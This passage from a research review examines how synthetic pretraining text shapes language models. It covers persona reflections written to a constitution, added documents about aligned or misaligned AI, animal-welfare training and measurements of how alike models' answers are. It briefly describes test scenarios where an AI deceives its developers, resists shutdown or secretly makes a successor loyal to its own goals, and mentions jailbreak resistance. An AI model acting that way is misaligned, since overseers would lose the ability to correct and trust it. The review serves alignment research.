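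In another test of binding, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts that called for that article. Across five tests, the early version cited the missing article at an average of 21 per cent of its normal rate. The standard version never cited a missing article, because it had never encountered those articles.

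These citations must come from pretraining, so the assistant draws on the installed persona. They are weaker evidence about values, because a model can cite an article on honesty without answering honestly. The early version also never cited one of the five missing articles, which had rarely appeared in the reflections.

The installed values lasted better than the binding results might suggest. Changing the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60 per cent had little effect on risky choices or on following the constitution. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values in every version, but the early versions still did better than the others. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry training restored most of what the models had lost.

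None of these tests included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, so it is unknown whether the installed persona would persist through it. Minder and colleagues note that some developers now use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that it can erode a model's values.

### Which parts of the method matter

Minder and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, using the smaller model.

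| Change to the method | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reflections in the third person | Follows the constitution about as poorly as the standard version |
| Summaries instead of reflections | The same |
| Learning from the reflections but not from the harmful documents | The same |
| Reflections on only the harmful or only the other documents | Follows the constitution less well |
| Reflections at the end of each document | Follows the constitution clearly less well, with slightly fewer risky choices |
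| Reasons for refusing in the reflections | Fewer risky choices, but follows the constitution less well |

The result for summaries rules out the explanation that any well-written addition to a web page would have helped. Third-person text had a weak effect, which fits the earlier finding that first-person statements instilled a liking for bears more strongly. Removing the harmful documents from the training signal eliminated most of the benefit, so the model seems to need to learn what other people write as well as how the persona responds to it.

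However, the smaller model never showed the change in value rankings, so these tests cannot show which parts of the method caused it in the larger one. None of the tests changed the constitution or added a second persona, so they also don't show whether one persona works better than several with the same principles.

### Objections to the preliminary version

The preliminary version covered only the smaller model. In an online discussion, one reader pointed out that its charts had no error bars and that the claimed advantage of early reflections seemed to depend on a single safety test. The researchers added error bars, accepted that some overlapped and agreed to look for better tests. The full paper supports the reader's doubt about early reflections, since all versions with reflections resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) better than the baselines, and late reflections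 were sufficient. The case for starting early now depends on the results about values.

The same reader asked whether filtering had failed because the classifier missed harmful text. The researchers agreed that the classifier was far from perfect, but cited other studies in which general filtering did not help. Another reader suspected that a model would copy its generator's limited abilities along with its moral views. The researchers had found no significant loss of ability and noted that reflections make up a small part of the text, but they had not tested whether the generator's safety limits the new model's safety.

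The models in the full paper are still tiny by current standards, and the tests of values still rely on forced choices, which may not predict what a model would write to a user or do as an agent.

### Stories about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added whole documents about AI systems, rather than adding a persona's comments to existing pages. They suspected that a model trained on many accounts of deceptive or power-seeking AI would behave that way when told it is an AI assistant.

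The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles and textbooks about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned choice. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. For the 2,671 questions based on articles, six generators wrote documents in which an AI faces a similar situation, with about 2,800 documents per question for each choice. The documents included news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction. The researchers left the 1,503 textbook questions without documents to test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

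The experiment used four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, synthetic documents made up about 1 per cent of the text. The table shows how often each base model favoured the misaligned choice.

| Text about AI systems | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
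| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect than removing most web text about AI. The effect carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised the right answer to each situation. Documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook ones.

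The added documents about aligned AI differed widely in form, but all supported the same choice. They resemble corpus B in the experiment proposed earlier, which has many styles but only one side of each question. The model evidently learned a single position despite the variety of form. This was intended here, but a developer who varied only the format of a synthetic corpus could get the same result by accident.

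Post-training reduced the difference between the models but did not remove it. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on unaltered web text still favoured the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one also trained on documents about aligned AI. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI now favoured the misaligned choice less often than the one trained on web text alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

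Timing mattered less than it did for Minder and colleagues. After post-training, models that had seen documents about aligned AI throughout training made misaligned choices 13.2 per cent of the time. Models that had seen them only in the last 1 per cent of training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, did so 15.2 per cent of the time.

The type of text may explain the difference. Tice and colleagues' documents average about 740 tokens and describe AI systems facing the kinds of choices that appear in the test. The reflections are far shorter and mostly comment on ordinary web pages, so in the test the model has to apply their principles to a new kind of situation. Adding text late may be enough to teach a model what AI systems do in familiar cases, but changing its broader priorities may take longer. Neither study tested the other's kind of text, so this is a guess.

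Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their post-training did not target the risks in the test. Adding the documents about aligned AI lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Concern for animals

Most people agree that an AI system should not deceive its developers, but they disagree about how much weight to give animals' interests. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's midtraining study, whose main comparison appeared earlier, is therefore a better example of installing a contested value.

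Their test, ANIMA, has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and city planning. A language model judges each answer by up to 13 criteria, including whether it considers animals' interests and whether it avoids unjustified certainty. The main comparison used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already post-trained. The table shows how the effect faded as the researchers trained the model on unrelated instructions.

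| Unrelated examples after the animal-welfare training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

In a separate experiment, the researchers started from the base model and compared two sets of 5,400 documents. One set presented concern for animals as good practice in general. The other also presented it as something well-trained AI assistants naturally develop. The model showed noticeably more concern after training on the second set, which fits the idea that text can shape the assistant persona by describing what assistants are like.

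Models trained on animal-welfare documents also showed more compassion for people, a subject the documents did not mention, than models trained on documents about urban density. A developer who installs one opinion may therefore shift the model's other opinions, in directions that are harder to predict than in this case.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh recognise that the fading conflicts with Tice and colleagues' results. They suggest that the order of training could explain the difference, because Tice and colleagues started from base models. But ordinary fine-tuning also greatly reduced concern for animals in the experiment that started from a base model. The amount of text may also matter. The main animal-welfare dataset had about 5 million tokens, whereas even Tice and colleagues' late addition had about 500 million.

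The results also depended on which model wrote the documents. With the same prompts, documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3 for Grok-4-Fast. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini wrote better training data. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was also the judge, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own writing. Nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human experts.

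### The case for one set of values

Minder and colleagues want an assistant's values to be clear, transparent and open to control. They argue that an assistant without a chosen persona may value things that nobody intended. A written constitution lets users and critics read the intended values and compare them with the assistant's behaviour. If one of its articles turns out to be harmful, the developer can identify and change it.

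Human writing, however varied, also contains few examples of some traits an assistant needs. Marks and colleagues mention comfort with being switched off and the ability to cooperate with many copies of oneself, which few people or fictional characters have had reason to develop. Developers who want an assistant with these traits probably have to describe them.

The claim of transparency is only partly convincing. Anyone can read the constitution, but the model learns from 51.4 million reflections that apply it. A person reading one a minute for eight hours every day would need nearly 300 years to check them all. The meaning of each article in each case depends on the generator, whose own preferences may affect the result in ways that the constitution does not reveal.

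### The case against

Copying one author's written values into millions of conversations can also suppress legitimate disagreement. Ziems and colleagues argue that goals based on human needs tend not to have universal solutions. Many ethical guidelines include principles such as safety, privacy and justice, but people differ over how to put them into practice. For example, one person may support library fines as justice for the next reader, while another opposes them as unjust to families who cannot pay. A constitution that ranks justice highest does not resolve this dispute, so the generator has to do so each time it writes about fines.

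Copies also repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose a council asks five advisers whether a proposed fine is lawful, and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 0.1 per cent of the time. If the advisers are five copies of an assistant that make the same errors, that figure stays at 5 per cent. Human advisers share some errors too, so the real difference is smaller, but a second copy is still a poor check on the first.

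These experiments also raise the question of who should choose the values. A reader of the preliminary version of Synthetic Persona Pretraining worried that values chosen because they sound good might have little to do with what real people want, and proposed modelling the persona on an actual person. The researchers replied that an invented persona was easier to control. Another reader proposed a committee of widely respected people from different meditative traditions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh call for several groups to decide together which values to install, and for developers to disclose what they add to the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues leave the choice of values open and warn that anyone could use such methods to install harmful ones.

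### Rules of conduct and contested opinions

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because uniform rules of conduct do not require uniform opinions. Researchers in pluralistic alignment study how models can serve people with different values, and an assistant can do this while following the same rules with everyone.

| Situation | A rule for the assistant | An opinion about what people should do |
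|---|---|---|
| A council asks whether to fine late readers | Report the evidence on both sides accurately | Libraries should charge fines |
| A cook asks how to roast lamb | Give safe cooking temperatures | People should not eat lamb |
| A son asks whether to tell his mother about her diagnosis | Do not mislead him about it | He should tell her |

The reasons for uniformity apply mainly to the second column. Users need to know that an assistant will not mislead them, and nobody benefits if some copies deceive people and others do not. The reasons against uniformity apply mainly to the third column, where informed people reach different conclusions.

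Tice and colleagues tested conduct, such as whether an AI system deceives its developers or resists shutdown, and most of the results from Minder and colleagues also concern conduct. Only the animal study installed a view on which many people disagree, and the effect faded quickly. These experiments therefore support the idea that pretraining text can make assistants follow common rules, but they are weak evidence about whether it can install opinions.

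The division is not always clear. The scope of a rule against helping to harm others depends on whether "others" includes lambs. A ranking of values in one column can also affect the other. An assistant that puts truthfulness before care in its own conduct might start advising the son to tell his mother, although the rule only requires the assistant to be honest with him. In AIRiskDilemmas, an AI system makes the choice, so the results cannot show whether the ranking also affects advice to people.

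A developer could add a rule that the assistant present the main positions on contested questions fairly. Every copy would then behave alike without pushing users toward the same conclusion. But the developer would still have to decide which questions count as contested, and the assistant could present only positions it had learned well enough to explain.

### One assistant persona among many corpus personas

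Synthetic Persona Pretraining leaves most documents without a reflection, and in the rest the marker separates the assistant persona's voice from the author's. A model could therefore learn to follow the constitution after the marker and still imitate other personas elsewhere, such as a furious tenant or a strict librarian.

Released models offer some evidence that such a separation can survive post-training. Marks and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 with "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format. The model continued the text as part of a computer file instead of writing a poem, much as a base model might.

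But the separation is incomplete. In another experiment, the assistant persona's preferences influenced text in the user's voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message in which a coin toss would decide the assistant's task. Heads meant calculating a probability with dice, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across similar prompts, the base model usually gave each result a probability of around 50 per cent.

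That influence is harmless in the case of poison, but it would matter if the assistant persona's opinions spread to other characters in the same way. A developer could test for this by asking a model, before and after installing a persona, to write about library fines as two different people. Suppose the strict librarian at first supports fines in 90 per cent of texts and the poor parent in 30 per cent. As calculated earlier, the difference between them contributes about 0.30 bits to the spread of answers. If the parent's support rose to 80 per cent afterwards, the contribution would fall to about 0.01 bits, even if the two still wrote in very different styles. Minder and colleagues report no such test.

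Keeping many personas is also risky. In the preliminary version, the researchers noted that the installed persona was still one among many and that some of the others, learned from raw web text, could be unsafe. If users can easily steer a model towards those, a well-designed assistant persona offers limited protection. Removing harmful text did not make their models safer, and the researchers had no other solution.

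One reader suggested writing the reflections in several styles, so that a model would still have learned some of the same principles if it slipped into another persona. The researchers replied that they had used a single persona to keep its behaviour consistent, but that more diversity might help. Developers could also write reflections for several personas who follow the same rules of conduct but disagree about library fines. Such a corpus might combine reliable conduct with a range of opinions, if the generator preserved the personas' disagreements.

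## Observations of released models: how alike they are, and why

Different chatbots often give similar answers to an open question. Synthetic pretraining text could be one reason, since several developers train on text from the same few generators. But these models were also trained on overlapping web pages, and their post-training may be similar too. The similarity between released models is therefore easier to measure than to explain.

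### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of how alike models' answers are. They filtered real conversations with GPT-4 and kept 26,070 queries that have many good answers, such as a request for a motto. They put 100 queries from this collection, called Infinity-Chat, to more than 70 models and reported the results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times.

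Within a single model, the average embedding similarity between answers to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some models from different companies shared whole phrases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto.

For each query, the researchers also picked out the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models. These came from about eight different models on average, whereas they should all have come from one if each model's answers were distinctive.

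The study's main example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional chart of the 1,250 answers, most clustered around "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver.

The way the researchers sampled answers accounts for some of the repetition. They used a temperature of 1, but they also used a setting called top-p, which mildly sharpens the distribution. It adds tokens from most to least probable until their probabilities total at least 90 per cent, then discards the rest. If four possible next words have probabilities of 70, 22, 5 and 3 per cent, top-p keeps only the first two and raises their probabilities to 76 and 24 per cent.

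Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic data may cause the similarity between models. They tested neither explanation and left the question to later work.

Their human ratings point to another possible cause. Developers often post-train an assistant with a reward model, which scores its answers. Reward models matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed about an answer or found several equally good. An assistant trained on such scores could learn to favour one of several answers that people like equally.

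### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the comparison with unrelated queries. Even if two answers about time express different ideas, they will look more alike than an answer about time and one about phone cases. The researchers therefore measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same query. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8.

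The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Neither study collected human answers to the same queries, so it is unclear how much more alike the models' answers are than people's would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the two clusters. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4, a pickpocket in 16.4 and a weaver in 13.6. These add up to more than 100 because some answers offered several metaphors. In a set of answers that the original researchers supplied, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3.

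They summarise such a distribution by its effective number of ideas, e^H, where H is the entropy in natural units. Two equally common ideas give a value of 2. The 617 answers with a single metaphor gave 1.86, because most used the river and the alternatives were rare. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* more cautiously describes two prominent regions of the chart.

One dominant metaphor is, if anything, less varied than two clusters. But time was among the least diverse of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so it makes models look more alike than they usually are.

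A prompt can bring out ideas that a model already produces occasionally, so these rare alternatives matter when choosing a remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues report that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, but in Yao's experiment, asking models to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. Both results may be right, because Yao measured the spread of opinions rather than the similarity of whole answers.

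### Similar meaning in different forms

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures of content and form. They used 279 open questions from Infinity-Chat, with at least 30 answers per model to each. For every measure, they calculated the average distance between two answers from the same model, two answers from different models and two answers drawn at random from the whole set. They combined the three distances in one score:

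N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

A score of 1 means answers from different models are as alike as repeated answers from one model, and 0 means they are no more alike than random answers.

| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
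| Emotions expressed | 0.062 | 0.115 | 0.325 | 0.797 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Richness of vocabulary | 21.57 | 38.18 | 46.46 | 0.332 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Type of closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The models expressed similar content but differed in wording, especially in how they opened and closed an answer. Models look more alike when compared by embeddings than by any of the other 24 measures.

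Embeddings also matched human judgement only moderately. People rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with their ratings of meaning, compared with 0.606 for the sentence-by-sentence measure. The correlation between embedding similarity and their ratings of form was 0.140, which was not statistically significant.

The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be converging. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings and found that output diversity had fallen over three years of model releases. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024 and 2026 in five model families. The embedding distance between families fell by 10 per cent, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6 per cent.

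Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Model size and architecture also changed between releases, so Qiu and colleagues do not attribute these trends to any one cause.

These results suggest that a developer who mixes several generators will get more variety in form than in content. Schaffelder and Gatt's student models showed the same pattern, with more varied wording but no clear gain in semantic diversity. But none of the 25 measures records which side an answer takes, so the results cannot show whether the models would agree about library fines.

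### Models compared with their own training data

Some narrowing may occur before post-training. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested this on OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families with public training text. They took fragments of three to five tokens from that text and compared the two to four tokens that actually came next with those the model generated.

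Most fragments have only one real continuation, so the researchers could not simply count the alternatives for each. They measured variety across all pairs of fragments and continuations instead:

1. Calculate the similarity between every two fragments, on a scale where 1 means identical, and put the results in a matrix K_X.
2. Multiply each value by the similarity of the corresponding continuations to get a second matrix, K_XY.
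3. Divide both matrices by the number of pairs, n, and calculate the entropy of each from its eigenvalues λ, as S = −Σ λ ln λ.
4. Subtract the entropy of the fragments from that of the pairs, which leaves S(K_XY/n) − S(K_X/n), and raise e to this power.

The result is an effective number of distinguishable continuations. If a fragment occurs twice, the result is 2 when the continuations are completely different and 1 when they are identical. The table shows how far each model's number fell below that of its training text with three ways of choosing tokens.

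| Model | Always the most probable token | Top-p of 90 per cent | The model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 35% lower | 15% lower | 12% lower |
| Pythia | 33% lower | 12% lower | 8% lower |
| GPT-Neo | 31% lower | 12% lower | 8% lower |

Sharpening explains much of the gap, but some of it remained when the researchers sampled from the model's unchanged probabilities. The gap also persisted with longer fragments and continuations, and in models with about 7 billion parameters.

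Pythia and GPT-Neo were trained on The Pile, a text collection released before chatbots were widely used. If the gap is real, models can therefore lose variety without synthetic pretraining text or post-training.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that, at the end of pretraining, the mean entropy of OLMo 2 and Pythia models equals their mean cross-entropy. Entropy here is the spread of a model's predictions for the next token, and cross-entropy is how badly it predicts the real one. Cross-entropy can never be lower than the entropy of the data itself, so a model whose entropy equals its cross-entropy makes predictions that are, on average, at least as spread out as the real text.

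Both findings could be true, because they use different measures. Token entropy treats "Leeds" and "Bradford" as no more alike than "Leeds" and "yesterday", whereas Wu and Farnia's measure takes similarity into account. A model could spread its probability over many tokens that are similar in meaning. Neither measure covers the opinions in a whole document.

### The river in base models

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the repeated metaphors in base models. They first tested OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two sets of models whose developers released versions from each stage of post-training. Answers to most queries were already very similar after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The later stages increased the similarity only a little.

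The researchers then fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instructions and 30 examples of metaphors. None of the examples covered the five test topics or used the expected comparisons. The model still developed a favourite comparison for four of the five topics, so fine-tuning can bring out a preference that its examples do not contain.

In further tests, the researchers added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When they added the model's most common metaphor, it appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the new answers. When they added the sixth most common, it appeared in 1 to 12 per cent. Adding a food metaphor once, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect on any topic, but the model learned the food metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times.

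Finally, they tested base models without any fine-tuning. When Llama only had to complete a sentence about time, it compared time to a variety of things, including a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence. The table shows each base model's most common comparison after this change.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
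| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

These results show that models' answers can converge without preference training. They do not show where in the pretraining text the favourites come from. People have long compared time to a river, so a base model may have learned the comparison from human writing. But people also post chatbot conversations online, and the model may have learned from those what usually follows a cheerful offer of help.

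Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other two models before its answers converged, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data may have included more text written as instructions and answers. Qwen3's developers used a large amount of synthetic text. This is one of the few observations of released models that point towards synthetic pretraining text as a cause, but it rests on three models and five metaphors, and the researchers did not examine any pretraining corpus.

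### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) searched training data for the origin of another repeated pattern. They had OLMo 3 and small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each write 5,000 stories from prompts that asked only for a story. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words. More than half mentioned a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias.

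The researchers compared how often these words occur in the generated stories, in published novels and in the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models with public data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
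| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in post-training stories than in pretraining fiction, although "keeper" is not. Only about 4 per cent of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words. The share is 3.0 per cent in the data for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0 per cent for preference training and 10.9 per cent for reinforcement learning.

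The evidence therefore points to post-training, especially its later stages, but even there the words are far too rare to explain how often the models use them. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which are common in the post-training stories, and that models then favour safe alternatives. They did not post-train OLMo 3 again without the lighthouse stories, which would be a direct test.

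Fortier and colleagues' results suggest that the base model may also contribute. Comparisons that the base model already favoured were much easier to strengthen through their fine-tuning than unfamiliar ones, and lighthouses were Qwen3's most common comparison for hope even before post-training. A few thousand stories might be enough to strengthen an existing preference, though writing a metaphor is a different task from writing a story.

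### One base model, several assistants

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of OLMo 3 7B that had the same pretraining data but different post-training. The Think version learned from 2.3 million synthetic answers with written-out reasoning, which came from two generators. The Instruct version started from Think's first stage, then learned from 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning.

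The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured their semantic diversity with embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

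All these versions share a base model, so pretraining data cannot explain the differences between them. The Instruct version regained some of the diversity that Think had lost in fine-tuning, probably because its examples came from more sources. Hiding the reasoning did not make Think's answers more diverse, so the loss did not come from the answer format.

Fortier and colleagues found that convergence already exists in base models, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training removes most of the diversity. These results are compatible because a base model can be much more likely to give one answer than any other and still produce many alternatives when it continues a text. Post-training can then make the most likely answer the model's normal one.

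A loss of diversity can be an improvement if the lost answers were wrong. In one programming test, 38 per cent of the loss remained when the researchers considered only correct answers. This justification does not apply to questions without a correct answer.

### From similar answers to similar opinions

The PRISM task comes closer to measuring values because its prompts cover contested topics. On PRISM, the Think version lost 78 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity, more than on nearly any other task. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether answers to the same prompt contradicted each other. Contradictions still outweighed agreement in the Think version's answers, but not in the Instruct version's.

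The Think version's answers could therefore take opposite positions even though their embeddings had become very similar. The researchers could not tell whether the disagreement reflected a real range of views or just inconsistency. For the Instruct version, they concluded that both wording and positions had become more uniform.

An opinion survey would measure positions more directly. Comparing a base model's answers with those of its post-trained version would show the effect of post-training, but not the effect of synthetic text in pretraining, because both versions share the same pretraining text.

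Base models are also hard to survey, because researchers have to add a prompt to get an answer. In Fortier and colleagues' experiment, four friendly words changed the most common comparisons, so a survey could end up measuring the effect of its own prompt. Multiple-choice answers may also not predict what the model writes in free text, as Liu and colleagues found with personas.

Comparing models from different countries would not show why their opinions are alike or different. The developers of several Korean models and of a German-English one used NVIDIA's web corpora. If those models gave similar opinions, the cause could be the pages NVIDIA had rewritten, the original English pages or shared post-training data. If their opinions differed, the cause could be the languages, the local web pages or each company's choices in post-training.

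### Why synthetic pretraining is hard to isolate

To measure the effect of synthetic pretraining text, researchers need models that differ in that text and as little else as possible. Released models rarely meet this condition.

| Comparison | What differs | Difference in synthetic pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different companies | Web text, size, architecture, post-training | Mostly undisclosed |
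| Releases from different years | The same, plus the date of the web text | Mostly undisclosed |
| A base model and its post-trained versions | Post-training | None |
| A model's output and its own training text | Source of the text, way of choosing tokens | None |

The developers of KORMo, Solar Open and Trinity Large report how much synthetic text they used, but these models also differ in size, languages, source pages, generators and post-training. Comparing only three models cannot separate the effects of that many factors. Even a model whose developers deliberately added no synthetic text may have learned from machine-written pages collected from the web.

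One cause can also hide another. In the library example, 70 per cent of human texts support fines. A model trained only on human text and sampled at a temperature of 0.5 supports fines in 84 per cent of its answers if a single token decides the position. A model whose training texts are 30 per cent synthetic, with all the synthetic texts supporting fines, supports them in 79 per cent of its answers at a temperature of 1. A researcher who saw only the answers would find the second model less one-sided, although its training data is more one-sided.

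Researchers can remove this difference when they control the temperature, as they can with openly released models. Differences in pretraining and post-training data remain, because the models have already learned from that data.
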